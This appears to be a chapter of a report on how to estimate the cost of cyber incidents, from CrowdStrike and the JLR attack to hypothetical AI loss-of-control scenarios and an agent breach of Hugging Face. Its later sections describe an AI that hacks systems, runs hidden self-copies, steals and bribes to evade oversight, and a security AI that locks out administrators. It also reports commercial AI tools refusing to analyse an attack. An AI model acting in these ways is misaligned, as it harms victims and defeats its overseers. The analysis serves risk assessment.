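Business interruption insurance usually has a waiting period, often 8 to 12 hours, and pays nothing for outages that end within it. It also has a limit, the most the insurer will pay. Suppose the shop's policy has an eight-hour waiting period and a limit of \$100,000, and the shop loses \$11,200 of income an hour, excluding recovery expenses.

| Hours down | Income lost | Insurer pays | Insured share |
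|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | \$67,200 | \$0 | 0% |
| 9 | \$100,800 | \$11,200 | 11% |
| 15 | \$168,000 | \$78,400 | 47% |
| 20 | \$224,000 | \$100,000 | 45% |
| 40 | \$448,000 | \$100,000 | 22% |

Lengthening the outage from 9 hours to 15 raises the shop's loss by two-thirds but the insurer's payment sevenfold. Beyond about 17 hours, the shop bears all of the additional loss. Because the insured share varies so much, multiplying the insured loss by a fixed factor does not reliably give the economic loss.

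Some insurance policies cover losses from the first hour of an outage if it lasts longer than the waiting period. Many policies also have a retention, an amount the firm must cover itself before the insurer pays anything.

### Mapping which firms depend on a supplier

When a shared supplier fails, modellers apply the same formula to each firm that depends on it and add up the results. They find these firms by mapping who uses which supplier, which they can do from public technical records, such as the internet addresses behind a firm's website and email, and from firms' insurance applications. They then estimate how long each firm was down and how much of its revenue depended on the supplier.

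Indirect dependencies are easy to miss. On October 20, 2026, one of Google Cloud's three London zones failed for about eight hours, and customers of the online bank Revolut could not make card payments for much of that time. ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained* quotes Scott Dawson, who runs a payments company, asking how many banks know whether their backup supplier uses the same Google infrastructure as their main one. A bank whose two suppliers share that infrastructure would wrongly appear protected on a map that shows only direct suppliers.

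The best-known estimate for an outage at a shared supplier concerns the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 \$5.4 billion* (2024), published five days after the failure, estimates the direct losses of the Fortune 500 (the 500 largest US companies by revenue), excluding Microsoft. It attributes \$1.94 billion of the losses to healthcare companies, \$1.15 billion to banks and only \$36 million to manufacturers.

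Parametrix, which sells outage insurance, based its estimate on its records of past cloud failures and its live monitoring of 6,000 technology businesses, but did not give a formula in its announcement. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* describes the total as lost revenue plus increased expenses. If so, the estimate may be too high for firms that avoided some of their usual costs, but it leaves out every company outside the Fortune 500 and the time of stranded passengers.

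The announcement also gives an average of \$44 million "per Fortune 500 company". That must be the average for the 125 companies affected, because spreading \$5.4 billion over all 500 would give about \$11 million each.

Parametrix expected cyber insurance to cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the loss, or \$540 million to \$1.08 billion, because large companies have high retentions and their policy limits are low compared with what an outage can cost. Fortune (2024) reports that the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter estimated the insured loss at \$300 million to \$1 billion, and the risk analytics firm CyberCube estimated it at \$400 million to \$1.5 billion. These two estimates may include firms outside the Fortune 500, so the three ranges are not strictly comparable.

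CyberCube also estimated that the failure of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, on October 20, 2025 caused insured losses of \$38 million to \$581 million. Its models combine a map of companies' technology suppliers with the terms of their insurance. Waiting periods may explain much of the 15-fold range, since the outage lasted up to 15 hours for some customers and much less for others. In the shop example, a difference of a few hours can change the insurer's payment from almost nothing to nearly half of the loss.

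The AWS range excludes uninsured losses, but later press reports have described it more broadly. International Business Times' *Billions Lost to Server Outages in 2025* describes it as "direct losses", and TechRadar's *Not prepared for cloud outages?* as "material damages". The International Business Times article also gives \$581 million as the combined losses from failures at AWS, Microsoft's Azure and Cloudflare.

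### Jaguar Land Rover

The attack on JLR in late August 2025 disrupted one company and caused losses at others that depended on its orders, whereas the CrowdStrike and AWS failures disrupted many firms at once. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British non-profit that rates the severity of cyber events, estimated the cost to UK organisations at £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. It published the estimate in October, while JLR was still restarting its factories.

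The Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated that each week without production cost JLR's UK plants £108 million in lost profit and fixed costs. That is about £15 million a day, between the turnover and profit figures above. It assumed about five weeks with no production, followed by a steady recovery from October 8 to early January. A steady recovery over those 12.7 weeks loses as much output as a complete stop of about 6.4 weeks, so JLR's loss would be roughly

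$$(5 + 6.4) \times 108 \approx 1{,}230 \text{ million pounds}$$

It also assumed that JLR would run at 120 per cent of its normal output for three months to catch up. This would recover about 2.6 weeks of production, worth up to £280 million before the cost of extra shifts, and leave JLR with a loss of at least about £950 million. This is a rough reconstruction, but it fits the BBC's *JLR hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history, say analysts*, which reports that JLR bears more than half of the £1.9 billion.

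Most of the rest falls on JLR's suppliers. The Cyber Monitoring Centre applied the same production assumptions to them and assumed that JLR would keep the key ones solvent. If many had failed, the cost could have been much higher. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *JLR & Production Resilience* reports that one supplier dismissed 40 people, almost half its staff. The government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to JLR, but this is a transfer rather than an extra cost to the economy.

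The estimate excludes JLR's overseas operations and any ransom. The Cyber Monitoring Centre also leaves out legal liability, fines and harm to individuals, partly because it can't know these soon after an event and partly because many such payments only transfer money from one party to another (Infosecurity Magazine, *New UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Introduces 'Richter Scale' for Cyber-Attacks*). It also estimates the cost of failures that involve no attacker, such as an IT failure at Britain's air traffic control provider (Muncaster, 2026, *NATS Air Traffic Control Failure Cost UK Economy £33m*).

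Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover profit slumps after cyber attack* reports that the attack could have cost up to £5 billion and affected almost 3,000 organisations. These figures seem to come from the Cyber Monitoring Centre's severity scale, on which an event in the same category costs £1 billion to £5 billion and affects more than 2,700 organisations. The Centre counted over 5,000 organisations affected by this attack.

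### Following losses to suppliers and customers

Adding up every firm's lost sales would count some of the same money more than once. If an outage prevents the sale of a £40,000 car containing £25,000 of bought-in parts, the carmaker and its suppliers lose £65,000 in sales between them, but the buyer spends only £40,000 less. The Cyber Monitoring Centre largely avoids this problem by counting each firm's lost profit and fixed costs instead of its lost sales.

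To follow losses through a whole economy, economists often use an input-output model, based on a table of how much each industry buys from the others for each pound of its own output. If $A$ is that table and $f$ is the change in what final customers buy, the change in each industry's output is

$$x = (I - A)^{-1} f$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The formula adds up an endless series of smaller and smaller orders. Suppose that each £1 of cars needs £0.50 of parts, that each £1 of parts needs £0.20 of other parts, and that customers buy £100 million less of cars. Carmakers order £50 million less of parts, parts makers order £10 million less from each other, then £2 million less, and so on. Orders for parts fall by £62.5 million altogether.

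Total output falls by £162.5 million, but this figure again counts the parts more than once. Counting only value added, which is an industry's sales minus what it buys from other firms, avoids this. Carmakers lose £50 million of value added. Parts makers also lose £50 million, which is 80 per cent of their £62.5 million fall in output. The combined loss is £100 million, the same amount that customers didn't spend.

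The standard model assumes that firms have no inventories and can't switch suppliers, so it tends to overstate the effect of a short outage. It can also greatly understate the effect of losing a cheap but essential input. For example, an airline spends a tiny share of its budget on security software, but the CrowdStrike failure grounded flights. The model calculates how lost orders affect suppliers, so estimating the losses of customers who can't get what they need requires a different version.

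Customers would bear most of the losses if a payments system failed. In October 2023, the London insurance market Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies published a scenario in which an attack on a major payments system disrupts business around the world. They estimated that the world economy would produce \$3.5 trillion less over five years than it would have without the attack. This figure is a weighted average of the estimates for three versions of the scenario, which differ in severity.

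The world produces more than \$500 trillion of goods and services in five years, so the loss would be about 0.7 per cent of output. That share makes the estimate less implausible than it sounds, but no attack of this kind has happened. The total also depends heavily on assumptions about how long payments would fail and how quickly economies would recover. Because the estimate models an extreme case, comparing it directly with one company's recorded loss would be misleading.

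### Where NotPetya's \$10 billion comes from

NotPetya is often described as the costliest cyberattack in history. Russian military intelligence released this data-destroying malware in Ukraine in June 2017, and it spread to companies around the world. The usual figure for its cost, \$10 billion, is a White House estimate. Tom Bossert, the US homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, confirmed the figure to the journalist Andy Greenberg for a 2018 *Wired* article. The White House did not publish a calculation for it.

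Greenberg's article also lists losses at individual companies, including \$870 million at the drug company Merck, \$400 million at FedEx, \$384 million at the building materials company Saint-Gobain, \$300 million at the shipping company Maersk, \$188 million at the food company Mondelez and \$129 million at the consumer goods company Reckitt Benckiser. These six losses total about \$2.3 billion, less than a quarter of the White House figure. The remaining losses may well be real, since the malware also hit many smaller firms and much of Ukraine's government, but nobody outside the White House can check them.

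Even the company figures don't all measure the same thing. Reckitt's is for lost sales, and Maersk's is for the effect on its profits. Merck later claimed \$1.4 billion from its insurers, far more than the loss Greenberg lists. The insurers refused to pay, arguing that their policies excluded acts of war. New Jersey courts sided with Merck, and the remaining insurers settled in 2024. An insured loss can therefore stay uncertain for years, even if nobody disputes how long the outage lasted.

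### Testing estimates against later accounts

The share of missed sales that a firm later recovers is one of the hardest assumptions to check. If the shop in the earlier example recovered 70 per cent of its missed sales instead of 30 per cent, the outage would cost it \$246,000, about a third less. Customers will probably return after an hour-long outage, but after a week many will have bought elsewhere. An airline can't sell a seat on a cancelled flight later, though it may rebook the passenger.

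Modellers usually publish before anyone knows such details. Leiserson (2025) writes in *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* that the Cyber Monitoring Centre's experts aim to assess an event within 30 days. He admires the results but says the Centre will need to validate its first assessments as more data become available.

The Cyber Monitoring Centre's first assessment put the cost of the attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op at £270 million to £440 million. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that Marks & Spencer alone lost about £300 million, which is compatible with that range. But Marks & Spencer had publicly forecast that figure in May 2025, a month before the assessment came out, so it isn't an independent test of the estimate.

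Delta Air Lines' August 2024 filing with the US financial regulator allows a better check, this time of Parametrix's estimate for the CrowdStrike outage. Delta said it lost \$380 million in revenue and incurred \$170 million in expenses, but saved \$50 million on fuel because of cancelled flights. The net cost of \$500 million is 58 per cent of the \$860 million that Parametrix estimated for six airlines together. That total is plausible if the other five lost much less, but the average of \$143 million per airline is far below Delta's loss.

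According to Evo's *Jaguar Land Rover losses continue post cyber attack*, JLR's production was back to normal by mid-November, about seven weeks earlier than the Cyber Monitoring Centre had assumed. If output recovered steadily from October 8 to November 15, the lost production would equal a full stop of about 2.7 weeks, instead of the 6.4 weeks implied by the Centre's assumption. This would reduce JLR's estimated loss by roughly £400 million.

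However, there is little sign of the three months of extra production. Computer Weekly reports that revenue from January to March 2026 was 11 per cent lower than a year earlier. Without the extra production, the reduction would be up to £280 million smaller. At the original figure of £108 million a week, the estimate for JLR itself would then be £120 million to £400 million too high. The estimate for suppliers is probably also too high, because it used the same production assumptions.

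JLR's accounts can't confirm or refute the estimate of £108 million a week. Full-year revenue fell by 21 per cent, or about £6.1 billion, to £22.9 billion, but the company was also winding down older models and facing US tariffs and stronger competition in China. Evo puts the cost of the attack at nearly £260 million by the end of December. That figure presumably covers response and repair, because lost sales would appear as lower revenue.

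## Costing incidents that have not happened

Surveys, loss records and outage models all start from an incident that has happened. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophic cyber incident, so anyone estimating the cost of one has to cost an imagined scenario, model the steps that would lead to it, or ask experts how likely it is.

### From 130 works to 12 scenarios

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research estimated the costs of loss-of-control scenarios that other researchers had written. They started with 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, and filtered them in three steps.

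The researchers first looked for scenarios, meaning passages that either narrated the events leading to an outcome or argued in detail how an AI system could cause it. They kept the 40 that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control, from the European Code, the US Senate bill, the Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus. They then dropped those whose outcomes were too vague to cost, which left 12.

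For about half of the 12 scenarios, Stix and colleagues borrowed an existing estimate for a similar disaster. For example, they costed an AI-assisted bioweapon attack by averaging two estimates of the cost of COVID-19, \$13.8 trillion and \$15 trillion. For the rest, they did their own rough calculations. In one scenario, an email assistant gradually makes people anxious about writing to each other. They assumed that 1 per cent of the 274 million adults in the US would develop an anxiety disorder. They then multiplied those 2.74 million people by \$2,305 each in medical costs to get \$6.3 billion a year.

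Four of the 12 scenarios end in human extinction, two in pandemics and two in the failure of critical infrastructure. War, economic disruption, mass manipulation and a cybersecurity incident account for one each. Stix and colleagues think extinction may be overrepresented because its cost is easy to calculate. To calculate it, they averaged the world's total wealth, \$487 trillion, with an older estimate of \$600 trillion that values each life at \$50,000.

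Stix and colleagues count one cybersecurity incident among the scenarios, which is arguably too low because they sorted the scenarios by outcome. In a scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux, a security AI locks administrators out of their own systems in pursuit of "perfect security", and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. Stix and colleagues classify this as an infrastructure failure, but the AI also disables computers without its operator intending it to.

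One estimate of the cost of a computer lockout is \$13.3 trillion, the average of two figures obtained by scaling hurricane damage up to the entire US economy. Hurricane Maria caused \$90 billion of damage in Puerto Rico in 2017, or 87 per cent of the island's yearly output. The same share of US output is \$25.4 trillion. A similar calculation for Hurricane Sandy gives \$1.28 trillion. The comparison is weak because hurricanes destroy buildings and a computer lockout does not. The choice of average also matters because the two figures differ 20-fold. Their geometric mean, which is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, is \$5.7 trillion.

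### The superhuman hacker

The scenario that Stix and colleagues do classify as a cybersecurity incident comes from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah and colleagues, 2022). In goal misgeneralization, a system learns the wrong goal because that goal and the intended one led to the same behaviour during training.

In the story, a company trains an AI system to write software changes, which human programmers accept by clicking a "merge" button. The system learns to pursue the clicks rather than useful software. When it is confident that nobody will notice, it hacks into other computers to run illicit copies of itself. The copies steal billions of dollars from financial systems, and the AI uses the money to bribe people to click the button. It also empties the bank accounts of anyone who tries to stop it. Shah and colleagues call the story "quite implausible", though they know of no technical reason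 why it couldn't happen.

The cost estimate takes only a few steps:

1. Stix and colleagues take the phrase "billions of dollars" from the story.
2. They interpret it as \$3 billion, which they call conservative, with a range of \$2 billion to \$5 billion.
3. They use the \$3 billion as the measure of severity.
4. They use the same \$3 billion as the measure of persistence.

The estimate therefore includes only the theft, not the cost of finding the copies, repairing the hacked systems and investigating the fraud. But stolen money is a transfer, since the people who take the bribes gain the \$3 billion that the banks lose. The cost to society could be far below \$3 billion if the clean-up were cheap, or far above it if people stopped trusting banks. The story doesn't contain enough detail to tell which.

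### A scale from 0 to 100

Stix and colleagues wanted to plot everything from a few billion dollars to human extinction on one graph, so they converted dollars to points on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\log_{10}(\text{dollars})}{\log_{10}(5.5 \times 10^{14})}$$

A cost of \$1 scores 0, and \$550 trillion, roughly their estimate for extinction, scores 100. The score is the base-10 logarithm of the cost in dollars, divided by 14.74 (the logarithm of \$550 trillion) and multiplied by 100. IBM's 2025 average for a data breach, \$4.44 million, has a logarithm of 6.647 and scores about 45. The \$1.4 billion threshold that Stix and colleagues use for a national-level event has a logarithm of 9.146 and scores about 62.

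Each tenfold increase in cost adds 6.8 points, and each doubling adds 2. An average breach is therefore 17 points below the national threshold, although the threshold is 315 times higher in dollars. The scale also makes the estimates look more precise than they are, since the range for the superhuman hacker, \$2 billion to \$5 billion, covers less than 3 points.

Stix and colleagues put the cheapest scenario at \$30 billion when explaining their scale, which would score about 71. But their list of estimates includes two cheaper scenarios, the superhuman hacker at \$3 billion (64 points) and the email assistant at \$6.3 billion (66 points). The \$30 billion may be a slip, but anyone who relied on it would overstate the cost of the hacker scenario tenfold.

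The error bars on the graph are 50 per cent confidence intervals, calculated with a standard formula for small samples. When there are only two estimates, the interval runs from one to the other. The formula treats the estimates as random draws from a population of estimates, but Stix and colleagues chose them, so the true cost doesn't have a 50 per cent chance of being between them.

### Where the \$1.4 billion threshold comes from

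The \$1.4 billion threshold on the graph separates deviations, the mildest of the three degrees of loss of control, from bounded loss of control. Stix and colleagues based it on the Department of Homeland Security's *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011), which lists events serious enough to test the preparedness of the whole US. The list includes cyberattacks against data that cause economic losses of at least \$1 billion. Adjusting for inflation gives about \$1.4 billion.

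The list has a lower threshold of one death or \$100 million in losses for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. Stix and colleagues chose the highest economic threshold they found. With the lower one, the boundary would be about \$140 million, or 55 points, and more incidents would qualify as bounded loss of control.

The threshold fits AI incidents poorly. The category covers attacks that compromise the "integrity or availability" of data, meaning attacks that alter data or make it unusable. It doesn't mention data that a thief copies and leaves intact, so the theft of source code and credentials from Hugging Face might not qualify, however much it cost. The Department also lists both kinds of cyberattack as hostile acts by people, and its list of accidents includes dam failures and chemical spills but no computer failures. The public summary explains only that expertise and available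 data informed the thresholds, and the full results are classified.

The Department of Homeland Security also kept deaths and money separate because it considered a single measure of both infeasible. Stix and colleagues combine the two whenever they put a dollar value on a pandemic or extinction.

More recent rules for AI companies also use monetary thresholds. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) put the law's threshold at \$1 billion of economic harm, whereas OpenAI tracks capabilities that could cause more than \$100 billion. Halstead and Righetti see the hundredfold gap as a sign of little agreement on what counts as catastrophic.

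| Amount | What it represents | Score |
|---|---|---|
| \$4.44 million | IBM's average data breach, 2025 | 45 |
| \$1 billion | SB 53's threshold | 61 |
| \$1.4 billion | National-level event, adjusted for inflation | 62 |
| \$3 billion | The superhuman hacker | 64 |
| \$5.4 billion | Parametrix's estimate for the CrowdStrike failure | 66 |
| \$100 billion | OpenAI's threshold | 75 |
| \$13.3 trillion | The security AI that locks out administrators | 89 |

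The same event can exceed one threshold but not another. If an AI system had caused the CrowdStrike failure, the cost would have been more than five times SB 53's threshold but about a twentieth of OpenAI's.

### One dollar figure for two measurements

The graph has axes for severity and persistence, but Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for both, so all 12 scenarios lie on a diagonal line and the second axis adds no information.

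The graph bases both severity and persistence on cost, so it can't show an incident that is cheap but lasting, or one that is costly but brief. Suppose copies of an agent's code keep reappearing on rented machines for two years, and removing them costs \$200,000 in total. The incident would score 36 for both severity and persistence, below an average data breach. The CrowdStrike update didn't search for new machines or resist removal, but its \$5.4 billion cost would give it 66 points for persistence, above the national threshold.

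The superhuman hacker scenario shows the problem. An AI that runs hidden copies of itself on other people's computers would probably be very hard to stop, but the size of its theft determines its persistence score. If it stole \$30 million instead, the score would fall from 64 to 51, even with the same number of copies.

Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures aren't always equivalent, but believe they are close enough for these 12 scenarios. They say persistence is hard to cost because most scenarios hardly discuss it. They also argue that longer disasters usually cost more, citing evidence from blackouts, heatwaves and recessions. That evidence supports a correlation between duration and cost, which isn't enough to justify using one number for both.

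They also caution that economic impact may not be the best proxy for severity, and suggest health or wellbeing as alternatives. They call some of their estimates extremely conservative. For a scenario with "decades" of economic dislocation, for instance, they counted only a loss the size of the first three years of the Great Depression. They left out some scenarios because the uncertainty was too great for a single figure to be meaningful. Leaving these out may bias the set towards disasters that resemble past ones, since those are the easiest to cost.

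All 12 scenarios cost more than \$1.4 billion, and Stix and colleagues infer from this that "loss of control" should not cover smaller events. But the absence of cheaper scenarios is no evidence about what incidents will cost, because researchers who write about future AI mostly choose to write about catastrophes.

### A model of AI-enabled worms

Another approach is to break a disaster down into steps and estimate each one. Halstead and Righetti, at GovAI, did this for worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on the computers they infect. They estimate that two such worms in 2017 cost roughly \$1 billion (WannaCry) and \$10 billion (NotPetya).

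Those two worms relied on powerful exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked in April 2017. Both attacks came within two months of the leak. Halstead and Righetti conclude that the main obstacle to launching a worm of this kind is getting such "elite exploits". They define an elite exploit as one that works without the victim clicking anything, lets the attacker run code remotely with at least administrator privileges, and works on more than 10 million systems.

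The next step in the argument is that many people would launch a worm if they could. Between 1998 and 2005, when security was weaker, individual hackers regularly released worms, some of which infected tens of millions of systems. If AI made elite exploits much easier to develop, some of today's hackers might do the same.

The last step is to estimate the damage. An accidental kill switch stopped WannaCry after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions of the two attacks could have cost around \$100 billion.

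In simplified form, the model is

$$\text{expected damage} = P(\text{at least one attack}) \times \text{damage per attack}$$

where the probability depends on how many people are able and willing to attack. For example, suppose that there are 50,000 moderately skilled hackers, that AI enables 25 per cent of them to develop an elite exploit, and that one in 10,000 of those able to do so would release a worm in a given year. That gives an average of 1.25 attacks a year and about a 71 per cent chance of at least one. If an attack costs \$5 billion, the expected damage from the first attack of the year is about \$3.6 billion. If only one in 100,000 would release a worm, it falls to about \$0.6 billion. The 25 per cent comes from the study, and 50,000 is within its range for the number of such hackers, but the other inputs are invented. They show how much depends on willingness, which nobody can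 measure directly.

### What the worm survey found

Halstead and Righetti made their own estimates and also ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. Each wave had between 17 and 21 respondents, a mix of cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). Respondents read an early version of the report and compared a situation in which AI stops improving with one in which a study at the end of 2025 finds that AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit within three months of full-time work. The default assumption was that anyone could download the models and run them without safeguards.

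Under the risk model, the second situation would add roughly \$1 billion to \$10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm attack. Respondents also estimated the total risk directly. Their median probability of at least one worm costing \$10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median estimate of the year's total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The direct estimates cover every attack in the year rather than just the first, which may partly explain why they are higher.

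Halstead and Righetti call these results order-of-magnitude guides. The survey ran from July 2025 to January 2026, before Anthropic's Claude Mythos, when AI models were good at finding flaws but poor at turning them into exploits. The median expert expected AI to give hackers this much help by 2031 and the median superforecaster by 2029, but both dates now look late. Halstead and Righetti don't think the condition has been met, because when they wrote, Anthropic had not publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. But they find it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable model of similar ability would meet it.

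The study is about misuse, so its estimates don't transfer directly to loss of control. For an accident, the number of willing attackers is irrelevant, and one would instead need the probability that an agent builds and releases a worm without being instructed to. The damage estimates are more useful, because a worm that wipes a company's data does the same harm whoever released it. But they cover only worms that can't rewrite their own code after release, and an AI agent directing a worm might be able to rewrite its code.

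### Asking 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) cover AI risks of every kind in a much larger survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study by MIT and the University of Queensland. Late in 2025, they questioned 272 experts in three rounds using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers.

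The experts considered 24 risks over the five years to late 2030 and estimated how likely each was to cause harm at each of five levels. Financial losses of \$1 million to \$100 million count as "substantial" and \$100 million to \$10 billion as "severe". "Catastrophic" means more than \$100 billion, more than a million deaths, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. Read literally, these definitions leave out losses between \$10 billion and \$100 billion, such as those from a worm somewhat worse than NotPetya.

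The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and companies continue as they are. The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* gives 21 per cent for the category that includes cyberattacks. It describes the one-in-five risk as mass harm "that could kill millions", but an outcome could count as catastrophic without any deaths if its economic cost was high enough.

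These answers are a weak basis for estimating the yearly cost of cybersecurity incidents. A 21 per cent chance of losing at least \$100 billion would mean an expected loss of at least \$21 billion over five years, or \$4.2 billion a year. But the category combines cyberattacks with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and an expert who answered 21 per cent may have been thinking mostly of deaths from a pandemic. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind, and that the percentages summarise beliefs rather than real-world frequencies.

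The percentages can't simply be combined either. Even with practical safeguards in place, the experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be above 71 per cent. That figure is too high because the categories overlap. For example, an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon belongs in at least two of them.

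The 95 per cent interval around the highest figure, from 16.9 to 26.4 per cent, shows roughly how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts. If the whole field is too worried or too relaxed, surveying more of its members will narrow the interval without making the average more accurate.

### Simulating a year from ranges

Experts can usually give a range more honestly than a single number. The Department of Homeland Security recorded a low, a high and a best estimate for the frequency and consequences of each event. A simulation can combine such estimates into a range for the yearly cost.

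Suppose that an expert is 90 per cent sure that the underlying rate of a certain kind of incident is between 1 and 10 a year, and 90 per cent sure that any one incident would cost between \$100,000 and \$10 million. In each trial, a computer picks a rate from the first range, uses it to draw the number of incidents in that year, and picks a cost for each incident from the second range. Four trials might look like this:

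| Trial | Rate picked | Incidents | Costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2 | \$0.4 million, \$1.5 million | \$1.9 million |
| 2 | 6.2 | 3 | \$0.6 million, \$1.1 million, \$4.1 million | \$5.8 million |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1 | \$14 million | \$14 million |
| 4 | 2.1 | 0 | None | \$0 |

The cost in the third trial is above the expert's range, as about one in 20 costs should be. These four invented totals average \$5.4 million, but a real simulation would run many thousands of trials. If the rate and the cost both follow lognormal distributions, the long-run average is about \$10.8 million a year. A simulation's main advantage over multiplying two averages is that it also shows how much the yearly total varies, including how often it would exceed a firm's insurance limit.

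The result is only as accurate as the ranges the expert gives. If the expert raises the upper limit for the cost of an incident from \$10 million to \$100 million and changes nothing else, the average rises to about \$116 million a year, almost 11 times as much. Running more trials doesn't help decide which limit is right. The simulation also assumes that how often incidents happen is unrelated to how much each one costs. If more capable agents caused both more incidents and worse ones, very bad years would be more common than in the simulation.

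### What expert judgement can add

An event that has never happened has no past frequency, so experts have to estimate the range. Their disagreements can also show which assumption matters most. In the worm study, its authors, experts and superforecasters broadly agreed on the size of the risk but disagreed sharply about how willing states would be to attack and how capable mid-level hackers are. Research on those two questions would therefore probably improve the estimate more than another survey about the total risk.

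Agreement between experts is weaker evidence than it looks, because they often rely on the same few studies. The respondents in the worm survey had read Halstead and Righetti's own draft before answering, so it isn't surprising that their estimates were similar in size. The answers are also hard to check afterwards. The forecasts for 2026 assumed that AI had already made elite exploits easy to develop. If it hasn't, a year without a major worm doesn't show that the forecasts were wrong.

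Researchers could measure some of the steps instead of guessing. For example, they could give AI models to a group of moderately skilled hackers, under secure conditions, and count how many developed an elite exploit within three months. This would measure capability, but researchers would still have to guess how many of those hackers would use their exploits.

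## Applying the cost models to an AI incident

Three of these methods can estimate the cost of the July breach of Hugging Face, although none was designed for a break-in by AI agents: a survey mean, records of other firms' losses, and a sum of the costs of the separate repair jobs. The estimates range from about \$310,000 to \$11.5 million. All of them are illustrative, because Hugging Face has not published what it spent and nobody can check which is closest.

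### Two figures from other firms' breaches

The quickest way to estimate the cost is to use a published average. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, which suggests using the US mean from IBM's 2026 survey, about \$11.5 million according to Claims Journal's *Cost of a Data Breach Reaches Record $5 Million on Average* (2026). But the company also has a large office in Paris, and the global mean is \$4.99 million. Using the US mean instead of the global mean more than doubles the estimate, and neither figure takes into account what the agents did.

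Recorded losses give lower figures. The Cyentia Institute's median for intrusions in 2024 was \$1.3 million, across firms of all sizes. For firms with revenue below \$100 million, its median across all kinds of incident was \$357,000, and 5 per cent of losses at the smallest firms exceeded \$9.1 million. If these losses follow a lognormal distribution, the two numbers also imply a mean:

$$\sigma = \frac{\ln(9.1/0.357)}{1.645} \approx 1.97, \qquad \text{mean} = 0.357\,e^{\sigma^2/2} \approx 2.5 \text{ million dollars}$$

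On a bell curve, the top 5 per cent begins 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. An insurer with thousands of small customers would need the \$2.5 million figure. For one company's breach, \$1.3 million is probably the best single figure from these records, because the median depends far more on the kind of incident than on the firm's size.

### Adding up the repair work

The third method lists the jobs Hugging Face had to do and prices each one. Outside forensic specialists supported the company, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists the mass replacement of credentials as part of the response that worked. Hugging Face also needed its own computing power. According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, commercial AI tools refused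 to analyse the attack because they couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker, so the company ran GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, on its own servers.

The staff numbers and days in the table are assumptions. A day of an employee's time costs \$1,000 in the low case and \$1,500 in the high case, including benefits and overheads. An outside specialist costs \$3,000 a day in the low case and \$5,000 in the high case.

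| Job | Low case | Cost | High case | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation by staff | 10 people, 10 days | \$100,000 | 30 people, 30 days | \$1,350,000 |
| Outside forensics | 3 people, 10 days | \$90,000 | 8 people, 30 days | \$1,200,000 |
| Computing for log analysis | Lump sum | \$5,000 | Lump sum | \$50,000 |
| Replacing credentials | 5 people, 3 days | \$15,000 | 20 people, 10 days | \$300,000 |
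| Rebuilding | 10 people, 5 days | \$50,000 | 30 people, 40 days | \$1,800,000 |
| Lawyers and notification | Lump sum | \$50,000 | Lump sum | \$500,000 |
| Total | | \$310,000 | | \$5,200,000 |

In the low case, Hugging Face rebuilds little more than the 41 workers on which agents ran code. In the high case, it spends eight working weeks rebuilding everything the agents could have reached. The company probably rebuilt much more than in the low case, because Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports that it rebuilt systems whenever it had doubts about them.

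The legal work may also have been harder than usual. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* points out that a victim may have to notify others of a breach before it knows who attacked it, and so make decisions with legal consequences without important facts.

### Why the answers differ

The survey mean includes lost business and notification costs, which the sum of repair jobs leaves out. In IBM's 2025 edition, lost business made up 31 per cent of the global mean and notification 9 per cent. No published figure shows that Hugging Face lost sales, and the agents read few customer records. If US firms' costs divide in the same way, removing both items from \$11.5 million leaves \$6.9 million.

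Hugging Face also ended the intrusion within days. In the 2026 edition, breaches that firms identified and contained in less than 200 days cost 13 per cent less than the overall mean. Applying that reduction would lower the estimate to about \$6 million, slightly above the high case. The two adjustments overlap, since slow breaches probably cost more partly because customers leave, but they explain most of the gap.

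Recorded losses are also lower because the \$1.3 million is a median rather than a mean, and because the records include only documented costs. A firm whose own engineers spend a month on repairs may never report their salaries as a loss.

On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of the bottom-up range is also about \$1.3 million. This agreement means very little, because changing the assumed number of engineers would remove it. The advantage of the bottom-up method is that it uses facts about this breach, such as the number of workers, and Hugging Face could replace each guess with an invoice or a timesheet.

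### What a longer intrusion would add

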